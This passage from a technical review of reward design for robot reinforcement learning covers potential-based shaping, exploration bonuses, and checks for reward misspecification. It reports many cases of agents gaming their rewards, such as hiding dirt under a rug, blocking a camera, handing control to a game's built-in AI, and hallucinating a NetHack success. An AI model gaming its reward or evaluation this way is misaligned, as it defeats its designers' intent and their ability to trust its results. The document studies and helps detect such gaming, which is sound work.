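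Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* demonstrates this with a simulated cleaning robot in a 5 × 5 grid. The robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts a square as clean if a rug covers the dirt. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when the robot was carrying some. After 500 episodes, the robot covered dirt twice and delivered none. Penalising it for covering or abandoning dirt, and adding demonstrations of correct cleaning, produced two deliveries. The experiment used only one layout, but the proof applies to any layout. If covering dirt is the best policy for the sensor's reward, it remains the best with shaping.

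### The sensor-change reward in this form

The reward that Hertweck and colleagues gave for a change in a sensor reading looks almost identical to a potential-based reward. Scale the reading z to lie between 0 and 1, and let Φ = αz. The sensor reward is then

$$r_{\text{change}} = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets is potential-based. The rest gives the arm a small reward at every step for being in a high-potential state, so the total depends on what the arm does. Adding this reward to the task reward could therefore change which behaviour is best.

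With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, raising the reading from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaving it there gives a reward of 0.3. If the formula included γ, the rise would give 0.296 and each later step would subtract 0.004. Over an endless episode, the discounted total would be −0.1, the same as for an arm that never moved, so training a policy on that reward alone would not favor moving over staying still.

Whether the formula should include γ depends on how the reward is used. Including γ keeps the ranking of policies unchanged when the reward is added to the task reward, but it would remove the only goal of a separate policy trained on that reward alone. Hertweck and colleagues used separate policies, so omitting γ gives those policies something to learn. Their penalty for moving the sensor reading the wrong way plays the same role as the minus term in a potential-based reward.

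### Information and opportunity

The original proof does not cover novelty bonuses. A novelty bonus depends on what the robot has seen before as well as where it is, so no fixed Φ(s) can describe it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) solves this by including everything the robot has observed in its state.

Their method uses a *Bayes-adaptive* model, in which the robot starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and updates these probabilities as it learns. Let h be the robot's history so far, h₀ its history before it has observed anything, and V*(s, h) the best return it can expect in physical state s given what it has learned. This value has two parts:

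$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

Suppose a block lies in one of ten closed drawers. A gripper next to the drawers starts with a better opportunity to find it than one across the room. Opening an empty drawer earns no reward and may leave the gripper no better placed, but it gives the robot valuable information because only nine drawers remain to search. The information a robot collects by watching random television pictures has no value because it cannot help the robot earn more reward.

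Lidayan and colleagues use this split to classify extra rewards. Visit counts and prediction errors signal information. Closeness to a goal signals opportunity, and so does a penalty for pushing a joint past its limit, because it marks a state as worse than the learner expects. A signal works badly when it does not match the value it stands for. Rewarding a robot for avoiding surprises makes sense near a cliff, but in a safe room it can lead the robot to stare at a wall.

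They then define the potential over the whole history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Their first theorem concerns *meta-learning*, where a program searches for a good learning strategy instead of a single policy. A shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning strategy if and only if it has this form.

In one test, a network learned to play a game with two levers. One lever paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the network had ten pulls to exploit the better one. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. Shaping with this potential helped the network learn a good strategy sooner, and the network still reached the best one. When the same count was used directly as a reward, the network learned to keep pulling the first lever that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

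The second theorem covers the ordinary case, where a robot learns one policy for one task. It requires a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit, so its total rise is limited. Once nearly all of that rise has happened, no policy can gain much by raising the potential further, so the best policy with shaping comes arbitrarily close to the best without it. Until then, the bonus can still reward exploration more than the task.

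Mountain Car, the simulated car from the noise experiment in the previous section, shows the difference between three ways of using the same measurement. The car has to reverse up one slope to build enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 per step until it arrives. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO ten times with each reward:

| Reward based on distance from the valley floor | Result |
|---|---|
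| Current distance, added directly | Explored further at first, then learned to avoid the goal and collect the bonus |
| Current distance as an ordinary potential | Kept the correct goal but did not speed up learning |
| Greatest distance so far in training, as a potential | Reached the goal sooner and kept the correct goal |

The ordinary potential probably failed because the car has to roll back down after each climb, and rolling back reduces its reward. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases, so the car loses almost no reward when it rolls back. The researchers smoothed this maximum over time because the car sometimes got further by luck before it could do so reliably.

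Liu and colleagues' contact bonus also rewards only improvements on the best score so far, but the program resets that score at the start of each episode. The potential then falls between episodes, so the second theorem does not apply to this bonus.

Prediction-error curiosity is harder to turn into a potential because the error can rise as well as fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into two potentials. The first is the error of a model that stays fixed during the episode, which attracts the robot to unfamiliar states. The second is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. A robot watching a television with unpredictable images cannot keep raising that accuracy, and the first potential gives it no lasting reward for staying there.

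### Paying a bonus and taking it back

The 2024 paper by Forbes and colleagues converts an existing novelty bonus automatically, so the designer does not have to invent a potential. Their basic method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode. It then subtracts everything it has paid, scaled up to offset the discount:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n-(N-1)} F_n$$

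F_n is the bonus at step n and N is the number of steps. The discounted bonuses add up to zero over every episode, so they cannot change which policy is best. The bonus may still guide the robot for a while because the deduction comes much later. The method requires that the episode end and that the bonus at each step not depend on actions the robot takes afterwards. Visit counts and RND meet the second condition, but a reward for how much the robot could still do from its present state usually does not.

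A more general method, generalised reward matching, can subtract each bonus earlier, for example ten steps after adding it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written this way, so the two descriptions cover the same set of rewards.

Both methods were tested in a small simulated grid where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a square was 0.025 divided by the number of visits to it in that episode, and the discount factor γ was 0.995. Delaying the goal by one step reduces the return by at most 0.005, while a fourth visit to a square adds 0.00625, so the unmodified bonus encourages the agent to linger. The versions in the table that take the bonus back also subtract its average value, which keeps the agent from learning that early steps are good and the last step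 is terrible.

| Exploration bonus | Training steps until reliable | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Unmodified | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent with the unmodified bonus learned to reach the goal but took longer than necessary to get there. Taking the bonus back after ten steps sped up training and made the routes much shorter. The adjustment for the average mattered most for the end-of-episode version, which never learned the task without it.

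Lidayan and colleagues object to deducting the whole bonus at the end of an episode, because what a robot has learned about its surroundings is still useful in the next one. A potential that measures information should therefore not return to zero. Their method keeps the potential's value between episodes, but its guarantee takes effect only late in training, whereas the deduction cancels the bonus in every episode.

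The deduction also grows quickly with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the program has to deduct about 4.5 times the original bonus if it gave the bonus 150 steps earlier, and about 23,000 times if it gave it 1,000 steps earlier. In Forbes and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an agent trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. Taking each bonus back after one step avoided the large deductions, but the agent still scored less than one trained with plain RND.

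### Adjusting the bonus for each action

Action-dependent shaping, the method that Forbes and colleagues proposed in response, corrects the bonus only when it would change the agent's preference. The program keeps separate value estimates for the task reward (V_E and Q_E) and the intrinsic bonus (V_I). For each action it calculates the bonus at which the action would look exactly as good as the agent's current policy:

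$$b = V_E(s) - Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) - \gamma V_I(s')$$

The corrected bonus is then

$$F' = \begin{cases} \min(F,\; b - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E(s,a) < V_E(s) \\ \max(F,\; b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ε is a very small number. Suppose the task value of an action is 0.8 and that of the current policy is 1. The bonuses still to come are worth 0.5 from the present state and 0.6 from the next, with γ = 0.99. Then b is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.594, or about 0.106. A bonus of 0.3 would make this worse action look better than the current policy, so the program reduces it to just under 0.106. A bonus of 0.05 would not, so the program leaves it alone. If an action is at least as good for the task, the program instead raises its bonus when necessary.

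This lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which the deduction methods do not allow. It also works without a fixed end to the episode. However, the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tried starting with the unmodified bonus and gradually phasing in the correction.

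In 20 runs each on Montezuma's Revenge, all the versions scored higher on average than plain RND, and the phased-in version's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.038). They also beat the method that fades the bonus out, which suggests that the agent benefited from keeping its bonus in the second half of training.

These three extensions were tested in games, grids and other simple simulations, not on robot arms. An arm that has never lifted the block would be a hard case for action-dependent shaping in particular, because its estimates of the task value would all be close to 0. The sign of Q_E − V_E, which determines whether the program lowers or raises a bonus, would then depend mostly on random differences between the networks' outputs.

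## Finding specification errors

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the task reward, so it does not correct a task reward that is wrong. Most robot projects add shaping rewards without this guarantee. Designers therefore need ways to find errors in a reward, ideally before a robot trains on it for days.

### Where errors enter

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors into three types and illustrates them with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little acceleration. *Misweighting* means using the right quantities in the wrong proportions, for example by penalizing acceleration too little. An *ontological* error means using the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A *scope* error means measuring a quantity only in some places or at some times. If the city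 monitors only its highways, for example, congestion may move to local streets.

On a real robot, the measurement itself can also be faulty, which adds a fourth type. Robots that handle objects have shown all four:

| Type of error | What the robot did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Pushed a box by leaning its torso on it | Moving the box forward earned more than touching it with both hands |
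| Wrong quantity | Flipped a brick instead of grasping it | The height of one point on the brick stood in for a grasp |
| Wrong scope | Gripped a brick in a way that made stacking impossible | The reward covered the grip during the lift, not its use afterwards |
| Faulty measurement | Held its hand between the camera and the object | One camera angle gave the human judges no sense of depth |

The box case comes from Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, the brick cases from Popov and colleagues, and the camera case from the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Each type of error needs a different repair: a new number, a new term, a check at a later stage, or a better sensor.

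Pan and colleagues also count a quantity missing from the reward as an ontological error. Dharna and colleagues describe such an error on a real machine, a fusion reactor whose learned controller had to keep the plasma stable. The controller succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor, and the reward did not include strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed the coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

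Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, but not robot manipulation. Five led to policies that did badly on the true objective, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly as the network got larger. In one traffic simulation, small networks let a car merge onto a highway. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. A reward that works with a small network should therefore be tested again with a larger one.

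### Before training: rank hand-made attempts

A designer can test a reward without training a policy. The designer scripts or records a few good, bad and half-finished attempts, uses the reward code to compute the return of each, and checks whether the returns rank the attempts as a person would.

Suppose the arm gets 1 − tanh(10d) per step for being close to the block, 0.5 per step while its touch sensor is on, and a single bonus of 10 for lifting the block, which ends the episode. An alternative version replaces all of this with 3 per step once the block is in the air, and lets the episode run to 150 steps. The table gives approximate returns without discounting, and lists the attempts from best to worst:

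| Attempt | Single bonus | 3 per step while lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the block at step 50 | 47 | 337 |
| Lifts the block at step 90 | 103 | 273 |
| Grips the block but never lifts it | 177 | 177 |
| Hovers 1 cm away | 117 | 117 |
| Stays 20 cm away | 5 | 5 |

With the single bonus, gripping the block forever earns almost four times as much as lifting it quickly. The alternative version ranks all five attempts correctly.

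Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs whose order under the reward matches the person's order, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1. The single bonus matches the person's order on five pairs and reverses it on five, so it scores 0, while the alternative scores 1.

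A reward can get a low score without encouraging the wrong behaviour. A plain task reward of 1 per step with the block in the air puts no pair in the wrong order, but it scores 0.84 because it gives all three failures the same return, 0.

The check should use the same discount factor as training. At γ = 0.99, the slow lift overtakes hovering and the single bonus scores 0.2 instead of 0. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting, shaping and trial-and-error design as sources of misalignment. The attempts should also start from the same position. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks without an end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the score unchanged only if the attempts in each pair share a distribution of starting states.

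*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* ran a similar check with two scripted policies before training its cleaning robot. Over 20 random layouts, the policy that covered dirt ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered none of the four pieces, while the policy that carried dirt to the bin ended with 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average. The trained robot later reached a reading of 23 with no deliveries, which could have been predicted from the check.

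### Loops, stages and cheap alternatives

The designer should then look for loops, which are sequences of actions that earn reward and return the scene to its starting state. For the arm, these include picking the block up and dropping it, and touching it and letting go. If repeating a loop until time runs out earns more than finishing the task, the reward needs changing.

Running the loops in the simulator is safer than only reading the formula, because the environment can create a loop that the formula does not show. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemies' health or shields. Some enemies' shields grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of defeating the enemies. Similarly, if an arm is rewarded for each push of a block, a basket with sloping sides could roll the block back every time,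 letting the arm earn the reward again.

For each stage, the designer needs to compare the return from staying in that stage with the average return from attempting the next one before the robot has learned how. This comparison explained why Popov and colleagues' arm held on to its brick.

A separately trained auxiliary objective does not have to rank attempts by how well they do the task, so the designer can compare the intended way of earning the reward with the easiest alternative. For the colour reading, one script would push the block and another would cover it by moving the gripper in front of the camera. If covering the block earns as much as pushing it, the auxiliary policy may never learn to push.

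These checks cannot find an exploit that nobody thought to script. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have low error on its test data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because training takes the policy into situations that the data did not cover. A designer can reduce this risk by adding attempts from trained policies to the test set, including every exploit found so far. Muslimani and colleagues collected varied attempts from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test world, scores from 12 attempts correlated closely with scores from 1,200.

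### How well people design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards. One common mistake was to judge how good each action was in each state, although the learner maximises total reward over time. In the lifting example, gripping for 120 steps at 1.4 per step earns 168, compared with 10 for a lift, even though each value may seem reasonable on its own.

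The experts also *overfitted* their rewards, adjusting them to suit one learning set-up. Separate computational experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm and its settings. Good results from one algorithm are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. A designer can test the reward by training again with another algorithm or different settings.

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the alignment score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of rewards for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They also saw 12 attempts ranked by the task's own performance measure rather than by a person.

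| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, score and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Practitioners also decided faster on average with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant and the times excluded producing the ranking. Since the score already summarised how well each reward matched the ranking, the study mainly shows that the score predicted training results and that people used it well.

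In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners a harder task: choosing eight weights for a reward that trains a simulated spacecraft to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and marked the better attempt in each of 148 pairs of videos. All 11 practitioners could see the return of each attempt under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it.

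The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, which is consistent with one reward that always worked and four that never did. Tuning still took many adjustments, with practitioners changing the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. On three simulated control tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained with the usual loss for human preferences.

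Other methods for comparing rewards need different information. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) list two distance measures, by Gleave and colleagues (2021) and Wulfe and colleagues (2022), that require a correct reward for comparison. A designer adding shaping to a trusted task reward already has one. Knox and MacGlashan (2024) use human preferences instead, but their check shows only whether a reward is misaligned, not by how much.

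### During training: measure, plot and watch

While the robot trains, the designer should log success using a measurement that is not part of its reward. For the lifting task, this could be a scale under the basket, whose reading would drop when the block is in the air. The designer should avoid using this measurement to choose between rewards or training runs, because repeated selection can favour policies that exploit the measurement's errors too.

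The measurement has to continue throughout training. Pan and colleagues found that in an Atari game, the faulty reward and the true one rose together at first, but further training on the faulty reward lowered the true one. In most of their environments, agents exploited the faulty reward even though it had a strong positive correlation with the true one.

A success measure is not an independent check on the reward if both have the same flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that appeared to find a character called the Oracle in 40% of its attempts at the dungeon game NetHack. The agent had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change their appearance at random. When one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. The researchers discovered this only when they examined the recorded attempts.

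Plotting each reward term separately can show which part of the reward the robot is exploiting. If the closeness term rises to its maximum while the lifting term stays at zero, the arm is probably hovering near the object. If the penalty for using force shrinks to zero, the arm might be moving more smoothly, or it might have stopped moving. Counting each kind of failure separately also helps, because one kind can become more common even as the overall success rate rises, as happened with Luo and colleagues' drawers.

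Video can reveal errors that none of the plots show. In another StarCraft II experiment in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to leave the area where the program controlled them, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Rewards had risen as expected, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The most useful clips to watch are failures with a high reward, attempts just before and after a sudden jump in reward, and a random sample. For a real arm, someone who knows the hardware should also watch, because a successful movement can still damage the arm.

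### After training: change the scene

A trained policy can look reliable because the test scene doesn't expose the error. The designer should therefore change one thing at a time: move a camera, change the block's colour, use a different object, or swap the positions of the target and a similar object. Luo and colleagues placed red cubes in two layouts, and only one exposed the arm's stacking errors.

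After such a change, the policy may fail because the reward was wrong or because the policy had never been trained on a green block. To tell which, the designer can replay the same recorded arm movements in the old and new scenes and compare the rewards. If the arm lifts the block both times but the reward drops in the new scene, the reward depends on something irrelevant to the task. If the reward stays the same but the policy fails when it controls the arm, the problem is more likely in the policy.

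The final test should use a second sensor with different weaknesses. A scale does not have a camera's blind spots, and a camera can show whether the gripper has picked up the wrong object, even if it weighs the same as the right one.

Policies trained in simulation also need to be tested in another simulator or on a real robot, because they may rely on errors in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues recount a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents learned to push ramps through walls by exploiting how the physics simulator MuJoCo handled contact. A simulated gripper could exploit the same kind of flaw even if its reward were correct.

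### Reading the symptoms

An error in a shaping reward that the designer adds to the task reward tends to show up as high reward with the wrong behaviour. An error in a separately trained auxiliary objective tends to show up as high auxiliary return with no task success, because the auxiliary policies collect little useful data. Several documented cases fit this pattern, but the novelty reward does not:

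| Case | How the signal was used | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle that rode in circles | Added to the task reward | High reward, wrong behaviour |
| Arm that flipped a brick | Added to the task reward | High grasping reward, no grasp |
| Arm that covered coloured pixels | Trained separate policies | High colour reward, little handling of the block |
| Game agent that watched flowers | Trained the game-playing agent directly | High novelty reward, little exploration |

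In the last case, from Dharna and colleagues, Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for every screen that differed enough from earlier ones. The agent left its first room, then stayed near animated water and flowers that kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for novelty fixed the problem. Novelty is an auxiliary objective, but the error looked like a shaping error because the reward directly trained the agent playing the game. The symptom therefore depends more on how the designer uses the signal in training than on what the signal measures.

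High auxiliary return without task success can also be normal early in training, since Hertweck and colleagues' simulated arms earned colour rewards long before they learned to lift. Logging how far the block moves helps distinguish this from a specification error. If the colour reward rises while the block stays still, the arm is probably exploiting the camera.

Some errors produce neither pattern. One of Hertweck and colleagues' four colour policies was almost useless, but the arm still learned to lift. A shaping reward that is nearly flat at the arm's starting distance may produce low reward and no learning. If the task reward itself is wrong, both approaches can produce high task reward with the wrong behaviour, and only an independent measurement or a person watching the robot will reveal the error.

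An error can also persist while the robot improves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking occurs only if the trained policy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. If success is the true reward and the starting policy is the reference, Luo and colleagues' drawer arm would not count as reward hacking, because its successes increased along with its wrong-drawer failures.

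### Automated detectors

Pan and colleagues built a test for detectors, programs that look for faulty policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compares a policy's actions with those a trusted policy, checked by people, would take in the same situations. The researchers tested three detectors on 74 policies for traffic and epidemic control, which one researcher had labelled acceptable or problematic. Given one policy of each kind, a detector gave the problematic one the higher anomaly score between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the detector and task. Guessing would achieve 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A robot arm learning from scratch has no trusted policy to compare with, and even if it had one, a difference in actions may only mean that the new policy is better at the task.

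Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and analysed 15,247 training episodes. The first version of their paper reports that 78.4% of the episodes the system flagged contained reward hacking (precision), and that the system flagged 81.7% of the episodes that contained it (recall). Both figures come from the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled. The researchers counted each of the other 13,091 as hacked if at least three of the six detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use those episodes to measure accuracy.

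The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes they labelled. Together with the reported precision and recall, this implies that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of normal episodes. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking, about 12% of its alarms would be correct, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

The episodes came from Atari games, simulated walking and running, grid worlds and three environments built to provoke reward hacking. None involved manipulating objects. A separate study of simulated robot control examined the trade-off between speed and precision. In another experiment, with 600 training runs in custom environments, hacking was less common with dense rewards than with sparse ones, and how closely the reward matched the true objective had an even larger effect. Frequent feedback therefore does not by itself make hacking more likely.

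Some of the detectors look for unusual reward patterns or action sequences. But the detectors for the two most common categories, which made up 71% of the hacking that experts found, compare the training reward with the true objective. On a real arm, these detectors would need the same independent measure of success that a designer needs to check the reward by hand.

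## Choosing between the two approaches

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the task and what the robot can measure. The table lists five designs in order of the task knowledge they need, from most to least. All five also need a way to test whether the robot has succeeded.

| Design | What the designer must know | What the robot must measure | Work for a new task | What an error can damage |
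|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stage shaping | The stages, their order, thresholds and weights | Positions of the gripper and objects, often contact too | New stages, thresholds and weights | The final behaviour, unless the reward is potential-based |
| Object-relation auxiliaries | Which objects matter and which arrangements are useful | Positions of the objects, or in principle their outlines in camera images | New relations if new objects matter | Robot time and the usefulness of the data |
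| Colour and touch auxiliaries | The object's rough colour and which sensors to include | Camera images, touch | A new colour range if the object changes | Robot time and the usefulness of the data |
| Touch-weighted curiosity | That the task depends on contact, and how much each sense should count | Images and maps of the force on the fingers | Possibly new weights | Robot time, and the final behaviour if the bonus joins the task reward |
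| Generic curiosity | How much novelty should count | Any sensor data, usually images | Possibly a new weight | Robot time, and the final behaviour if the bonus joins the task reward |

A method that needs less task knowledge from the designer may still need complex hardware. Liu and colleagues' contact bonus does not require the designer to know which contacts are useful, but computing it depends on the object's shape, exact position and goal position. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* uses force maps, in which each cell records the local pressure and sideways force. The paper predicts that images from camera-based touch sensors would work as well, but does not test them. A sensor intention, by contrast, can use a single on-off touch sensor.

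### The simulated lift

The most direct comparison comes from Hertweck and colleagues, who trained a simulated arm to lift a block using camera images and joint readings. The arm never learned the task with only the sparse reward. It did learn with sensor intentions, whether they rewarded set points or changes, but it learned fastest with a shaping reward for reaching and grasping the block. Hertweck and colleagues plot the learning curves but do not quantify the difference in speed.

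The curves measure training in episodes, so they leave out the time it takes to write the shaping reward and the effort of locating the block. Locating the block takes no effort in a simulator, but it does on a real arm.

Only a good shaping reward has this advantage. The arm trained with Vezzani and colleagues' averaged reward never inserted its peg.

### When a distance reward stops the arm from learning

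In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found that a simple shaped reward can do worse than a sparse one. They trained a simulated arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The sparse reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to its target, and 0 after that.

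Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) gives the policy the target as an input and reuses failed attempts. If the arm was meant to push the box to point A but pushed it to point B, the program stores the attempt a second time with B as the target. The copy counts as a success, so the policy learns how to reach B, and over many attempts it learns to reach any target. The standard off-policy algorithm DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none without it. Replacing HER with a novelty bonus for rarely visited box positions produced some progress only on sliding.

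Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a family of distance rewards:

$$r = \lambda\,\lvert g - s_{\text{obj}} \rvert^{p} - \lvert g - s'_{\text{obj}} \rvert^{p}$$

Here g is the target, and s_obj and s′_obj are the object's positions before and after the action. With λ = 0 the arm receives a penalty for the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it receives a reward for reducing the distance. The arm did not learn to solve any of the tasks with these rewards, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances, limiting large ones and adding a simple term for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

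In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. This can happen with the squared-distance reward, which did best of the rewards tested. Suppose the box is 10 cm from its target, and a clumsy push is equally likely to move it 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away. If the arm leaves the box alone, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 per step. If it pushes the box, the penalty is either 0.05² or 0.15², which averages 0.0125. The arm therefore gets less reward on average when it practises pushing, even though half its pushes move the box closer.

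Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success signal with a distance reward instead of adding the two together, and most versions of that reward gave no guidance until the gripper touched the object. Their experiment therefore did not test the staged rewards that designers usually write. They note that Popov and colleagues needed a more complicated reward for stacking.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later found that DDPG with HER could learn from dense rewards after all, but did best with sparse ones. One suggested reason is that a dense reward gives the Q network a more complicated function to fit than a sparse reward, which only requires it to separate success from failure. Without HER, DDPG usually learned more easily from dense rewards.

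Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, also found that HER did worse with a distance reward than with a sparse one. They used 13 simulated tasks for a robot arm and a robot hand. Their method first trains the object to move to its target by itself, which is possible in a simulator, and then rewards the robot for moving the object in the same way. Only robots trained with this reward solved the two hardest tasks, stacking three blocks and arranging a chain of five hinged blocks, although HER with an RND novelty bonus occasionally solved the three-block stack.

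Kilinc and colleagues' reward is still a form of shaping, since it requires the object's position, rotation and speed. HER also requires the object's position, to determine which target a failed attempt reached. It also requires the arm to touch the object by accident in some attempts. If the arm never moves the object, the substitute target is the object's starting point, and every copied attempt counts as a success whatever the arm did.

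### Sparse rewards on real robots

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. They trained 30 policies with each reward on an easy and a hard version of the task, using the same algorithm and settings.

| Reward | Reward per step | End of episode | Speed of learning |
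|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it | After 1,000 steps | Fastest |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 outside | After 1,000 steps | Slightly slower |
| Minimum time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still | Slowest and most variable |

After training, the minimum-time policies reached the target faster than the policies trained on the guiding reward, about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer. In the hard version, they even earned more of the guiding reward.

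However, the minimum-time version changes how the episode ends as well as the reward, and it requires the fingertip to nearly stop. The contact reward allows a cleaner comparison because it differs from the guiding reward only in lacking the distance penalty. Learning was a little slower with the contact reward, but the final policies scored as well on that reward as those trained with the guiding reward, or slightly better.

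Vasan and colleagues also used the minimum-time reward to train two real arms and two wheeled robots from camera images, on tasks that required no grasping. All four learned, with between 40 minutes and four and a half hours of motion per training run. For the two arms, the researchers also trained policies with a guiding reward that counted red pixels and gave more weight to those near the centre of the image. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and kept the target in view longer. The guiding reward needed no object positions, so shaping can sometimes avoid state estimation. It worked here because the camera was on the arm and the task was only to approach a target.

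The most useful result for a designer is a test to run before training. Vasan and colleagues let the untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. They consider ten times enough, which at 256 steps per network update means that about one update in eight includes a success.

The time limit per attempt affects how often the arm reaches its target. In 20,000 steps, one of the real arms reached its target about 13 times with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds, but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. A longer attempt gives the arm more time to find the target, but also more time to stay stuck in an unhelpful position.

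Grasping from scratch fails this test. If an attempt lasts 150 steps, 20,000 steps allow 133 attempts. In the easiest scene that Huber and colleagues measured, one random trajectory in 1,600 ended in a grasp, so 133 random attempts would produce 0.08 grasps on average, 120 times too few. A pretrained policy that succeeds in 12% of its attempts would produce about 16. The threshold comes from reaching tasks and one learning algorithm, so it is only a rough guide for other robots.

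### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In newer tests, dense rewards still tend to speed up early learning, but they do not always give the best final policy. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to rotate a crystal into a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a reward of −1 per step and 100 for reaching the target than with a dense reward, but its final performance was the same.

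*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) tested whether sparse rewards explained a competing method's poor results on two simulated reaching tasks. Training that method with the negative distance to the target as a reward narrowed its gap to the paper's own method by a factor of 3.6, with both methods still scored on the original sparse reward.

*AtomicRL* (2026) started from a pretrained robot policy and compared a reward for continuous progress with a reward for each completed subtask. The subtask reward gave better results with one of the two training algorithms. The researchers think that continuous rewards help most while success is rare, but later draw the policy towards small local gains. They therefore steadily reduce the weight of the continuous reward during training.

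None of these newer experiments compared a hand-written stage reward with sensor intentions on the same arm and task. The simulated lifting experiment from 2020 is still the closest to a direct comparison.

### Ten hours and six days

Two real arms have learned to lift a block with auxiliary policies. The arm of Riedmiller and colleagues took about 10 hours in 2018, and that of Hertweck and colleagues took about six days in 2020. It is tempting to read the difference as the price of giving up object positions, but almost everything else changed too:

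| | Lift in 2018 | Lift in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
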